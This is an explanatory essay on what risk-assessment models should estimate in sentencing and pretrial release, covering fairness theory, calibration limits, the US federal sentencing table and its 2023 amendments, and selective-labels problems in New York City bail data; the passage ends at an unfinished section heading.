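# Latent and observable worthiness in algorithmic decisions: what a classifier should estimate in sentencing and pretrial release

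## Worthiness, treatment and what a model estimates

In the theory of algorithmic fairness, two people count as equals for a given decision if they have the same worthiness. For a tax office, worthiness is income, so two people with the same income owe the same tax. There is less agreement about what it should be for a criminal court. The term does not imply praise, since higher worthiness in criminal justice usually brings harsher treatment.

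Courts make two decisions that depend on such a comparison. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the accused person until trial or keep them in jail. After a conviction, a judge sets the sentence. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) describes how some jurisdictions give the judge a risk score for one or both decisions. A machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases, computes the score from facts such as age and criminal history. The judge may weigh the score alongside other considerations.

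Sentencing and pretrial release decisions can depend on both desert and risk. Desert is what a person deserves for what they have done. Risk is the probability of a defined future event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest within two years. The two can support different decisions. A man of seventy who killed his brother in a quarrel over land may deserve a long sentence and pose almost no danger, while a young shoplifter may deserve little punishment but be very likely to steal again. Both matter at sentencing, but before trial the decision rests mainly on risk because no court has yet found the person guilty.

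Often, roughly speaking, the record shows desert but not risk, because it includes the offence of conviction but not what the person will do later. But desert can also be missing from the record. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) treats it as an unobserved variable, the decision a person would have received in the absence of unfairness.

### Aristotle's two kinds of proportion

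Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, base their account on Aristotle's analysis of justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. His rule, as they report it, is to treat equals equally and unequals unequally. A decision-maker can break it by treating equals differently or by treating unequals the same.

The rule cannot be applied until someone has said who the equals are. Splitting a cake evenly between two people looks fair, but less so if one of them is starving, or if the cake is a reward and one of them did twice the work. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, make this objection to definitions of fairness that require only similar outcomes for similar people. They call the principle empty because deciding which cases are alike requires a prior idea of fairness. Bothmann and colleagues start from this point. In their account, equality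 always results from a normative stipulation, meaning a choice about values that cannot be derived from data.

Aristotle distinguished two forms of proportion. In private dealings the persons do not matter: if two people make a contract, the only issue is whether what each gives balances what each gets. Nor does it affect the penalty for a killing whether a rich person killed a poor one or the reverse. This is arithmetic proportionality. When a state distributes goods or burdens the persons do matter, and each share should stand in the same ratio to the worthiness of the person who receives it. This is geometric proportionality. For a treatment t and a worthiness w, it requires that for any two people i and j

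t(i) / w(i) = t(j) / w(j) = k,

which is the same as t = k · w. If k is six months of prison per point of worthiness, a person with 4 points serves 24 months and a person with 8 points serves 48. Under arithmetic proportionality t = k for everyone, whatever their worthiness.

Strict ratios are rare in practice. Income tax, for example, usually rises in steps. Bothmann and colleagues therefore adopt a looser definition, in which a treatment t is fair if t = s(w), where w is worthiness and s is a monotonic function. As worthiness rises, the treatment may stay level but may never reverse direction. Courts need this looser definition because release and detention are only two values, so a rule that detains everyone above a cut-off has a single step.

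Risk fits awkwardly into Aristotle's scheme. The example of the killing treats penalties as arithmetic, with the same act bringing the same punishment whoever did it. A judge who adds two years because an offender seems likely to reoffend is applying geometric equality instead, since two people who did the same thing now serve different terms based on facts about them.

### The place of the model

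Worthiness can take three forms in this framework. It may be an observed feature, w = v, as with income for tax. It may be a latent quantity that nobody observes when the decision is made, w = z. Or it may combine the two, w = f(v, z), where the function f is a further normative choice. In lending, v might be the size of the loan and z the probability of default. For pretrial decisions, Bothmann and colleagues suggest the type of crime as v and the probability of reoffending as z. Their running example is COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool used in US courts.

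Before anyone trains a model, three normative questions need answers from outside machine learning:

- How should worthiness be defined?
- Which characteristics, if any, are protected attributes, such as race or sex, that may not count against a person?
- Which treatment function turns worthiness into a decision?

The answer about protected attributes can change the quantity to estimate, because Bothmann and colleagues would then use the probability a person would have in a fictitious world where the attribute has no effects. Once these questions are answered, the model is used only to estimate z, and no model is needed when worthiness is fully observed.

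The line between f and s is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a court detains people charged with violent offences if their risk exceeds 0.2, and everyone else if it exceeds 0.5. One can describe this rule as a treatment function with a different cut-off for each type of crime, or define worthiness as risk minus the relevant cut-off and detain everyone above zero, and the decisions will be the same. Either way, somebody chose 0.2 and 0.5, and a more accurate model would not have supplied them.

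Bothmann and colleagues conclude that a model cannot be unfair in itself, since it takes no action against anyone. It can lead a court to act unfairly by estimating z badly. They therefore reject the common view that fairness comes at the expense of predictive performance, and hold that fairness requires accuracy. Poe and El Mestari insist that a trade-off is real wherever groups differ in the population. But they mean a trade-off between accuracy and similar outcomes for groups, and Bothmann and colleagues do not define fairness as similar outcomes, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

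### Two gaps between the person and the score

Suppose a court cares only about risk, so that w = z, and let π(i) be the probability that defendant i will reoffend within two years. Nobody knows π(i), and errors can enter the score used in its place at two steps.

One source of error is coarsening, which happens because the model assigns the same number to everyone with the same short list of features x, perhaps age, number of prior offences and degree of the charge. The best it can do is the group probability π(x), the average of their individual probabilities. Take four defendants with identical features whose own probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The group probability is 0.3, which is wrong for each of them. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that if every difference in worthiness should make a difference to treatment, a court that relies on π(x) treats almost everyone unfairly, even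 if it has π(x) exactly right. This conclusion depends on the premise that every difference should matter. If the court instead uses a cut-off of 0.35, averaging doesn't change the treatment of the defendants at 0.1 and 0.2, who would go free anyway. The other two would be detained on their own probabilities, but are released because the group probability is below the cut-off.

The other gap is between π(x) and the model's output, π̂(x), which estimates π(x) from a finite number of past cases. Part of the estimation error shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, but another part remains if the form of the model cannot reproduce the true pattern. For example, a model in which risk can only fall with age cannot fit a risk that rises through the teens and declines afterwards.

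More data therefore improves estimation but does not reduce coarsening. To reduce coarsening, a designer has to add features, and each added feature leaves fewer past cases for each combination. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, describes using a short list of features as sacrificing incisiveness for robustness. A short list discards detail about the person, but the resulting estimates are more likely to be valid for the detail that remains. Dawid thinks courts may well find this sacrifice worthwhile.

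### Why nobody can check individual calibration

Both gaps would close if π̂(x) equalled π(i) for every person. Bothmann and colleagues call such a model individually well-calibrated, and fair treatment requires one if s is strictly monotonic. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker requirement that, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome.

Anyone with the records can check ordinary calibration by counting. Nobody can check the individual version, because each defendant lives through the two years once and either reoffends or does not. If 30 out of 100 people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, each of them may have had a probability of 0.3, or 30 may have been certain to reoffend and 70 certain not to. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) makes the same point with weather. In one world, the chance of rain is one half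 every day. In another, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is 0 or 1. Nobody could tell from records of past rain which world they were in.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove that if a forecaster gives a fixed output for each input and sometimes passes a test on a finite dataset, there is always another distribution of cases under which it is badly miscalibrated for individuals and passes the test at least as often. Their proof concerns outcomes on a continuous scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, obtained a related limit that applies even to the group probability π(x). If the features vary continuously, so that no exact combination recurs, a confidence interval for π(x) that assumes nothing about the data has a minimum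 width, however many cases there are. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that such intervals can shrink towards zero only if the effective number of distinct feature combinations is small compared with the square of the number of cases. With 10,000 past cases, that square is 100 million, so ten yes-or-no features are manageable, but thirty are not if the cases spread evenly over the combinations.

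Checking calibration within groups can still expose a bad model. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts match the frequency of rain over the year, but they fail on the odd days alone, when it either always rains or never does. Testing on more groups catches more bad models, so Bothmann and colleagues recommend checking that a model is calibrated, within some tolerance, on every subgroup that a computer can pick out from the features.

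Two models that each pass on very many groups may still disagree about particular people. Roth and colleagues use such disagreements to correct the models. If two models differ substantially over a large share of the population, one can use the disagreement to find a large group for which they predict different averages. The actual average in that group then shows that at least one of them is wrong. Correcting that model on the group also lowers its overall error. After a limited number of rounds of comparison and correction, the two models agree closely about almost everyone.

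The procedure guarantees agreement, but the models may agree well before they are accurate. It also requires both sides to accept the same data, so it cannot reveal a problem with the recorded outcomes. And the models still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who is in the remaining 1% and takes little comfort in the models' agreement about everyone else. They argue that an institution can be generous when so few cases remain. It could refer these cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction favours the person. A bail court could adopt either policy without knowing anyone's true probability.

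### Whether one person has a true probability

π(i) may not refer to anything. In a 1942 passage reprinted in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued against inferring "this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending" from "80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend". Allport thought the delinquent was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that full knowledge of the causes would show which. On that view every π(i) is 0 or 1, and only a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would be individually calibrated.

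The usual alternative equates a person's risk with the frequency of the outcome in a group of similar people. This runs into the reference class problem, because everyone belongs to many groups with different frequencies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from insurance. An insurer who groups a client only by year of birth computes one risk, and an insurer who groups the same client by sex computes another. A standard of fairness that sets each premium equal to the client's own risk is therefore untestable. The same problem arises in medicine. According to *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010), valid methods that use different risk factors can assign very different risks to the same patient, possibly because no unique risk exists.

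Dawid asks whether the frequency settles at some value, a "deep" risk, as one adds more background information. There is little evidence that it does, and evidence would be hard to gather because the matching group shrinks until only the person is left. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. Forecasts can still be useful, however. For Cain, a prisoner up for parole, Dawid would state the odds at which to bet on a violent act, given everything known about Cain and people like him. Others should trust those odds only as far as the forecaster's earlier forecasts have matched what happened. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. On this account, every probability is the output of a method that simplifies the situation and then applies a rule to the simplified version. When doctors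 told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, that figure was therefore her risk, though a different method could properly have given a different one.

If Dawid and Höltgen are right, and the case for them is strong, the demand for individual calibration should be read more modestly. A probability is relative to some body of information, so someone has to decide which information counts. Dawid suggests that a statute could list the permitted characteristics. Suppose it permits only a person's category on a violence scale with nine categories. A forecast is then valid exactly when it equals the reoffending rate in that category, and π(x) is the target. *Privilege Scores* (2025), which builds on the framework of Bothmann and colleagues, already does something similar by approximating individual probabilities with functions of observable features. Coarsening then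 follows from the legal choice of characteristics and is not a mistake by the model. Dawid would let a defendant appeal on the ground that the list leaves out something important about them, with the burden on the defendant to make the case.

### Latent quantity, label and estimate

Training data often record an event that is only related to the right one, whereas coarsening and estimation error both presuppose that the data record the right event. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) provides terms for describing this problem. Its construct space contains the features on which a decision-maker would ideally decide, its observed space contains the measurements used in place of those features, and its decision space contains the outcomes. For recidivism, the paper pairs propensity to commit crime, which nobody can see, with family history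 of crime, which can be looked up. It also pairs risk aversion with age.

Yeom and Tschantz apply the distinction to what a model predicts, which separates three quantities that are often all called "risk". For a sentencing score, the latent quantity is whether the person will commit another offence, caught or not. The label is usually whether past offenders were recorded as arrested again, a proxy for reoffending whose error may differ by race. For a bail score, the label is a recorded failure to appear in court. The estimate is the model's output. A model can predict its label very accurately and still estimate the latent quantity poorly, and testing it against more of the same records will not reveal the problem.

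How far to trust the label depends on assumptions about the world. Friedler and colleagues describe two, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the construct and observed spaces are essentially the same, so people who are similar in the records are similar in fact, up to a small error. Under "we're all equal", groups such as races or sexes have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. The second worldview has two readings. On the factual reading, group differences in the records come from how the records were produced. On the other reading, the differences may be real, but they arose from circumstances outside people's control, so a decision should disregard them.

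The two assumptions support different guarantees. Friedler and colleagues define a fair process as one that gives similar decisions to people who are truly similar. Under "what you see is what you get", a rule that treats people with similar records similarly achieves this. If measurement distorts some groups more than others, no rule can guarantee it. Under "we're all equal", a rule that gives groups similar outcomes guarantees non-discrimination, which means that the process does not widen the differences between groups. The same rule is unfair if the records were in fact accurate. Even with accurate records, a yes-or-no decision such as release or detention breaks the fairness guarantee, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

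Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unlikely to hold in practice, and propose intermediate ones with a parameter for how strongly the data are biased against a group. Poe and El Mestari caution that "bias" in statistics means a departure from the true value, whereas work on fair machine learning often uses the word for any difference between groups. A difference between groups in the arrest records does not by itself show whether the records are accurate. Evidence from outside those records can help establish how closely arrests track offences, but whether to disregard a real difference is a normative question about worthiness.

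### A worked example

Two convicted people, A and B, await sentence. On a scale from 0 to 10, the seriousness of the offence (v) is 8 for A and 3 for B. The risk of reoffending (z) is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. The combined score w is the average of v/10 and z, so w = 0.5 · (v/10) + 0.5 · z.

| Rule for worthiness | A | B | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence alone (v/10) | 0.80 | 0.30 | A |
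| Risk alone (z) | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Equal weights, with A's risk estimated at 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.45 | B |

Switching from the first rule to the second reverses the order of A and B, and no fact about A or B could settle which of the two rules to use. In the last row, the rule stays the same, but the order reverses because a model estimated A's risk as 0.05 when it is 0.2.

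How much an error in estimating risk matters depends on f. With equal weights, A leads by 0.05, so an estimate of A's risk below 0.10 reverses the order. Under offence alone, the same error changes nothing because risk is not counted. Under risk alone, it also leaves the order unchanged, because A already ranks below B and the estimate for A would have to rise above 0.6 to change that. If the offence carries 80% of the weight, no error in estimating risk can reverse the order. Even with A's risk put at 0 and B's at 1, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.44.

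The treatment function can also stop an error from changing anyone's treatment. If the court uses equal weights and imprisons everyone above 0.40, both people go to prison whether or not the model is right about A. With a cut-off of 0.44, the same mistake keeps A out of prison and sends B there, although A's offence was far more serious.

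## The US federal sentencing table: worthiness read from the record

Federal judges in the United States start every sentence from a table. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judiciary, issued its first guidelines in 1987, and judges sentenced 61,678 people under them in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. The table's rows are offence levels from 1 to 43, which measure how serious the crime was, and its columns are criminal history categories from I to VI, which measure the person's record. Each of the 258 cells gives a range in months of imprisonment, or life at the severe end.

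This is the simplest form of worthiness, w = v. Both parts of v come from documents in front of the judge, and the table turns them into a treatment. These four rows are from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025):

| Offence level | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6–12 | 8–14 | 10–16 | 15–21 | 21–27 | 24–30 |
| 13 | 12–18 | 15–21 | 18–24 | 24–30 | 30–37 | 33–41 |
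| 15 | 18–24 | 21–27 | 24–30 | 30–37 | 37–46 | 41–51 |
| 17 | 24–30 | 27–33 | 30–37 | 37–46 | 46–57 | 51–63 |

The ranges never fall as either score rises, so the table meets the looser, monotonic standard of fair treatment, but it does not follow Aristotle's strict ratio. In category I, from about level 16 upwards, the bottom of the range nearly doubles with every six levels, from 33 months at level 20 to 63 at level 26 and 121 at level 32. It rises faster at lower levels, from 6 months at level 10 to 21 at level 16.

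The table also sets how much weight a criminal record gets relative to the seriousness of the crime. The range of 24–30 months appears at level 17 for someone in category I and at level 10 for someone in category VI, so the worst record counts for as much as seven levels of seriousness. At level 43 the record makes no difference, because the range is life in every category. The Commission had to choose these weights, even though it can read both scores from the file.

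### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a woman fires a rifle recklessly in a national park and kills a camper. She pleads guilty to involuntary manslaughter.

1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets the starting level for this crime at 12 if the conduct was criminally negligent, 18 if it was reckless and 22 if it was reckless driving. She starts at 18.
2. She accepts responsibility, and the judge takes off three levels. Her offence level is 15.
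3. Eight years ago a court gave her two years in prison for burglary. A prior prison sentence of more than 13 months earns three points. Last year she got 90 days in jail for theft, and a sentence of at least 60 days earns two. She has five points, and four to six points put a person in category III.
4. Row 15 meets column III at 24–30 months.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) uses the same cell to explain how to read the table. The range is advisory. After finding it, the judge must weigh the other factors in the sentencing statute to reach a sentence that the Commission describes as "sufficient but not greater than necessary".

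Nobody had to predict what the woman will do. A clerk with the manual could do the arithmetic, and a classifier trained on earlier cases could at best reproduce the table's answer. Some of the inputs did require judgement. If the judge had thought her negligent rather than reckless, she would have started at level 12, and her range in category III, before any reduction, would have been 15–21 months instead of 33–41.

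### Why a prior record counts

The burglary and the theft were unrelated to the shooting, but they raise both ends of her range by six months compared with category I. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025) gives several reasons for counting them. A repeat offender is more culpable than a first offender and so deserves more punishment. A record also indicates that the person is likely to offend again. The chapter adds that repeat offending calls for a clear deterrent message and suggests poor prospects of rehabilitation.

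On the first reason, a person who offends again after a conviction has done something worse, because a court had already condemned their conduct. One objection is that a burglar who has served her time is punished twice if a later sentence adds months for the burglary. A defender can answer that the extra months are for the defiance shown in the new crime. That answer is convincing for a burglar who burgles again but much weaker for someone who once stole and has now killed through recklessness, although the points rise in both cases.

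The second reason avoids the puzzle about blame but raises another, because it lengthens a sentence for something that has not happened. If prediction justifies the points, then other good predictors should earn points too. The U.S. Sentencing Commission acknowledges that age and drug abuse correlate highly with reoffending, but says it left them out "for policy reasons". The two justifications differ most clearly on age. A nineteen-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a sixty-year-old man with the same record, but few people would call the nineteen-year-old more blameworthy.

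What the criminal history category measures depends on why a record should affect the sentence. If a record matters because it adds to blame, the category measures part of desert, and statistics on reoffending have no bearing on it. If a record matters as a predictor, the category estimates a latent quantity, the risk of reoffending. The point system is then a small risk model with six possible outputs, and the Commission chose its weights of three, two and one by hand. The judge still has nothing to estimate, because the Commission did the estimating when it wrote the rule.

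On either view, the score reflects only part of a defendant's past. The U.S. Sentencing Commission does not count foreign, tribal or expunged convictions, and it drops most prison sentences of more than 13 months after fifteen years and other sentences after ten. It never counts vagrancy or public intoxication. It scores an earlier crime by the length of the sentence the court pronounced, because states define and label offences differently. So if one judge gave 14 months for a burglary and another gave 13 for the same crime, the first burglar gets three points in a later case and the second gets two.

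### How rearrest data changed the points

In 2023 the Commission revised the points after checking them against rearrests. One change, explained in the Federal Register (2023), concerned "status points", the two extra points that had until then gone to anyone who committed a crime while on probation, on parole or otherwise under sentence. Over five years, 37.5% of people with any criminal history points received status points, which moved 61.5% of those recipients, or about 23% of everyone with points, into a higher category.

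The original Commission had expected status points to reflect a greater likelihood of reoffending. The later research found that they add little to what the rest of the score predicts. One plausible explanation is that anyone on parole has an earlier sentence, which already adds points to the score.

The new rule gives one point instead of two, and only to people who already have seven or more. If the woman in the example was on probation for the theft when she fired the rifle, the old rule would have raised her five points to seven, which is category IV and 30–37 months. Under the new rule she stays in category III, at 24–30 months. The remaining point seldom matters even for people with long records, because it changes the category only for someone with exactly nine or twelve points.

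The Commission could have dropped status points altogether if prediction had been their only purpose. It kept them for the longest records partly because, as it explained in its Federal Register notice, offending while under sentence shows a perceived lack of respect for the law. That reason concerns blame, so weak predictive value does not count against it. The Commission did not state in the notice how much of the old two points was based on blame and how much on risk, so the size of the cut looks like a compromise between them.

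The second change concerned people with no points, whom Category I had always grouped with people who have one. The Commission found that 26.8% of those with zero points were rearrested, against 42.3% of those with one, the widest gap inside any category. This is the coarsening described earlier, with one column covering two groups with very different average risks. Judges had apparently noticed a difference too, since in fiscal 2021 they sentenced 39.2% of zero-point defendants within the guideline range, compared with 47.4% of those with one point.

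Since November 2023, most people with zero points have been eligible for a two-level reduction in their offence level. At level 15 in category I, that lowers the range from 18–24 months to 12–18. A finding about future arrests therefore now alters the score for how serious the crime was. Anyone who used violence, possessed a gun in connection with the offence or caused a death gets no reduction, however low their risk. In effect, the rule has become a combination, w = f(v, z), with one estimate of z for the whole group written into the manual. Virginia's guidelines, by contrast, use a separate risk score for each person.

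The evidence for z has limits. Rearrest depends on police activity as well as on what people do. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Rearrest Data* (2024), which covers people released or placed on probation in 2015, counts arrests for breaking the terms of supervision as rearrests. It includes only US citizens, but 61% of the people who received the zero-point reduction in fiscal 2025 were not citizens, according to the Commission's *Zero-Point Individuals*. Foreign convictions add no points, so a person with zero points may have a clean record or a record in another country.

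The effects were still large. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 17,341 zero-point reductions in fiscal 2025, in 28.3% of the cases for which it had full information. In August 2023 the Commission also voted to make both changes retroactive, so some people already in prison had their sentences reduced. The Commission had changed its view of what their unchanged records predicted.

The third part of the 2023 amendment dealt with convictions for possessing marijuana for personal use. The Commission justified it by changes in the law, not by blame or prediction. It had found that such convictions added points for 4,405 people in fiscal 2021 and raised the category of 1,765 of them. It invited judges to go below the range in these cases by a "departure", a sentence outside the range for a reason the manual recognised.

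### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

The Commission abolished departures in November 2025. Judges can still sentence outside the range, but they now do so under the general factors in the statute. The Commission left the scoring of prior sentences as it was after the 2023 amendment.

Seven further amendments took effect on 1 November 2026, none of them devoted to criminal history. The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted 26 offence characteristics that no court had applied in five years and raised the money thresholds for inflation. Someone who evaded $120,000 in tax used to start at level 16 and now starts at level 14. In category I, before any adjustment, the range falls from 21–27 months to 15–21. The tax loss is a plain fact in the court record, but its place on the scale depends on a rule that the Commission can rewrite. Another amendment sets out how the table works and what kinds of sentence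 a judge may choose (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). The next one, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Adopted Unmanned Aircraft Amendment*, is due in March 2027 and does not change the criminal history rules.

### Discretion inside the record

So far the offence level and the category have counted as observed because a judge can read them from the file, but judges and prosecutors also help to write that file. *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing* (Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, 2025) separates facts that would be the same whichever judge heard the case, such as the type of drug, from facts that a judge decides, such as whether remorse is genuine. It places both axes of the federal table in the second group. The final offence level depends on whether the judge sees the defendant as an organiser or a courier, and the final category can depend on whether an earlier conviction involved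 physical force.

The usual test for racial discrimination can miss bias in how judges set the offence level. It compares sentences across racial groups after controlling for legal factors, so it compares people with the same recorded offence level and criminal record. Suppose two drug defendants in criminal history category I are both at level 26 before the judge considers their roles. The judge accepts that one was only a courier and takes off four levels, but refuses the other defendant the same reduction. Each then gets the minimum for their cell, 41 months for the first and 63 for the second. A test that controls for the final offence level shows no disparity, because both received the bottom of their range. If the two did the same job and the judge doubted the second because of race, the test has missed 22 months of discrimination.

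Leaving the final level out of the comparison can also mislead. If the second defendant really was more than a courier, the 22 months are warranted, and the simpler test would indicate discrimination that did not occur. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues say that criminologists tend to control for everything, while econometricians leave out whatever judges decide. They consider both methods biased by an unknown amount, and recommend running the analysis with many different sets of controls and reporting the full range of results.

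They tried this on 72,943 federal drug-trafficking cases from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. The first model controlled for sex, age, education, citizenship, drug type, conviction at trial and multiple counts. The second added the final offence level, the final criminal history category, pretrial detention, court district and reductions for helping the prosecution. They then tried adding each of the 31 possible combinations of those five variables to the first model.

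| Sentence length compared with white defendants | Without the five | With all five | Middle 95% of the 31 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 9% longer | 6% longer | 4% to 12% longer |
| Hispanic defendants | 11% shorter | 5% longer | 18% shorter to 18% longer |

For Hispanic defendants, even the direction of the result depends on the choice of controls, and Pina-Sánchez and colleagues draw no conclusion. For Black defendants, every combination of controls shows longer sentences, but the data did not include drug quantity. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded aggravating factor could explain the whole gap if it accounted for between 2.3% and 4.1% of the remaining variation in sentences and were more common among Black defendants by a similar margin. They expect drug quantity to meet the first of these low thresholds but doubt that it meets the second, because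 earlier research found no racial difference in the amounts seized at arrest. That research used data from 2001 to 2003, before fentanyl, which now accounts for a tenth of the cases.

Discretion may affect the first model too. Only 2.3% of federal drug cases went to trial in 2023, so the sentences in the study reflect decisions by prosecutors as well as judges. Prosecutors decide how many counts to charge and what to offer in return for a plea, but the study treats multiple counts and conviction at trial as fixed facts. If race affects those choices, even the estimates without the five disputed controls miss some discrimination.

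Prior record raises the same difficulty outside the federal system. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues also studied 2,116 people whom magistrates in England and Wales sentenced for shoplifting. The guidelines there tell magistrates to count only relevant previous convictions, so the number on the form depends partly on the magistrate's judgment. Men were at least 26% more likely than women to receive a custodial sentence, including a suspended one. Controlling for the number of previous convictions reduced that estimate by 15.2 percentage points, more than any other disputed control did. The data cannot show whether this is because the men had worse records or because magistrates were more willing to count men's convictions as relevant.

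A test that controls for the final scores examines only the treatment function s, that is, whether people with the same recorded worthiness get the same sentence. It cannot detect prejudice in the recording of v. Detecting that prejudice requires a measure of the conduct from before prosecutors and judges described it, such as the weight of drugs seized at arrest. The federal prosecutors' database last reported this weight reliably in 2003.

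## Bail in New York City: a risk seen only in people who are released

A bail judge in New York City has to decide on something that has not happened yet, whereas a federal judge can find everything the sentencing table requires in the case file. Police bring an arrested person before the bail judge within 24 hours, according to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), and the hearing usually lasts a few minutes. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, ask for bail money, order supervised release or keep the person in jail until the case ends.

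According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), New York was one of a handful of states that told judges to consider only flight risk from 2008 to 2013, the years that the main studies cover. Most other states also let judges consider the risk of a new crime. Worthiness in New York was therefore a purely latent quantity, w = z, where z is the probability that a defendant would miss a court date if released. It did not depend on guilt, and a serious charge mattered only if it made the defendant more likely to miss court.

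Court records show failures to appear, a broader category than flight. *Defining Flight Risk* separates the risk that a defendant will flee the jurisdiction from the risk that someone who stays in the area will miss a hearing. It divides the local risks by persistence, wilfulness, cost and how well they respond to intervention. Someone who boards a plane to escape trial and someone who oversleeps get the same entry in the record, though a text message the evening before might have brought the second person to court. The New York research uses the record as it is, so z covers both kinds of failure to appear.

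### The missing outcomes

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants whose records look the same, judges release 60, and 12 of the 60 (20%) miss a court date. The other 40 wait in jail, and guards bring them to court. If all 40 would have come back on their own, the rate of missed court dates for the whole group would be 12%. If none would have, it would be 52%. The records are consistent with any rate in between.

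This is the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) defines it with a true label Y\*, here whether the person would miss court if released, and a decision D. The dataset contains Y\* if the person is released (D = 1) and a blank otherwise (D = 0). A model trained on the released people estimates P(Y\* = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among people with record X whom a judge chose to release, but the court needs P(Y\* = 1 | X), the risk among everyone with that record. Even with a million defendants in the same proportions, the 20% estimate would be very precise, but the range for the whole group would still run from 12% to 52%.

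The 20% would hold for everyone if judges had picked the 60 at random. But judges see things that the dataset lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If they interpret this information well, the 40 in jail are riskier than the 60 released. If they interpret it badly, or if most of the 40 are in jail only because they could not raise the bail money, the two groups may be equally risky, or the 60 may be riskier.

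Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that weighting cannot help if the sample contains no people of a given kind. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so a dataset may contain no released murder defendants. They propose using the experts' decision as the label wherever experts almost always agree. They tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania. It made little difference to measured performance on the real data but a large difference on partly simulated data, which they had constructed so that the consistent decisions were correct. They concede that experts may also agree because of a shared misconception.

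A second judge can narrow the range. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge releases 80 out of another 100 such defendants, 18 of whom miss court. Now 20 outcomes are missing, so the rate for the whole group must lie between 18% and 38%. Chen and colleagues derive bounds like these for any number of judges. They also prove conditions under which the exact rate can be calculated. In this example, the lenient judge released 20 more people and had 6 more missed dates, a rate of 30%. That is the rate for everyone if the people whose release depends most on the judge are, on average, exactly as risky as the rest. This would be a coincidence, because these borderline defendants lie somewhere between the people every judge frees and the people every judge jails, and their risk need not match the overall average. Chen and colleagues call such conditions overly strong.

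### Lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues began with 1,460,462 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They dropped cases that never reached a release decision, mostly because the police had issued a ticket or the court had disposed of the case at the first hearing. That left 758,027 defendants. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

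Their model used age, the current charge, and the criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race or sex. It consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small flowcharts in which each new one corrects some of the error left by those before it. The researchers trained it on one set of cases and tested it on another. They also set aside 203,338 cases until the final version of the article, so that they could not accidentally tune the model to them. For brevity they call a missed court date in New York a "crime", so their well-known figures for reductions in crime are reductions in missed court dates.

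The model put the risk of missing court at 62.6% for the 1% of defendants it ranked riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. The judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have predicted it accurately but thought it too low to justify jail.

To tell these explanations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges in the same courthouse, month and day of the week saw similar defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by how often they released people. If strict judges merely tolerate less risk, they should jail everyone lenient judges would jail, plus the riskiest of the people lenient judges would release.

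Stricter judges did not jail defendants in order of predicted risk. The second most lenient group of judges could have made all its extra detentions by jailing the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of those detentions came from there. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13.0 percentage points and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction by raising it the full 13.0 points.

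This is the most convincing part of the study because it does not depend on any missing outcome. Every extra detention involves the kind of person whom a lenient judge released, so the data record what such people do when free. Jailing them is also known to prevent missed court dates, since people in jail are brought to court. The argument would be weaker if lenient judges were especially good at spotting who is safe, because the people they release would then be less risky than their records suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found evidence against it.

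### Releasing people whom judges had jailed

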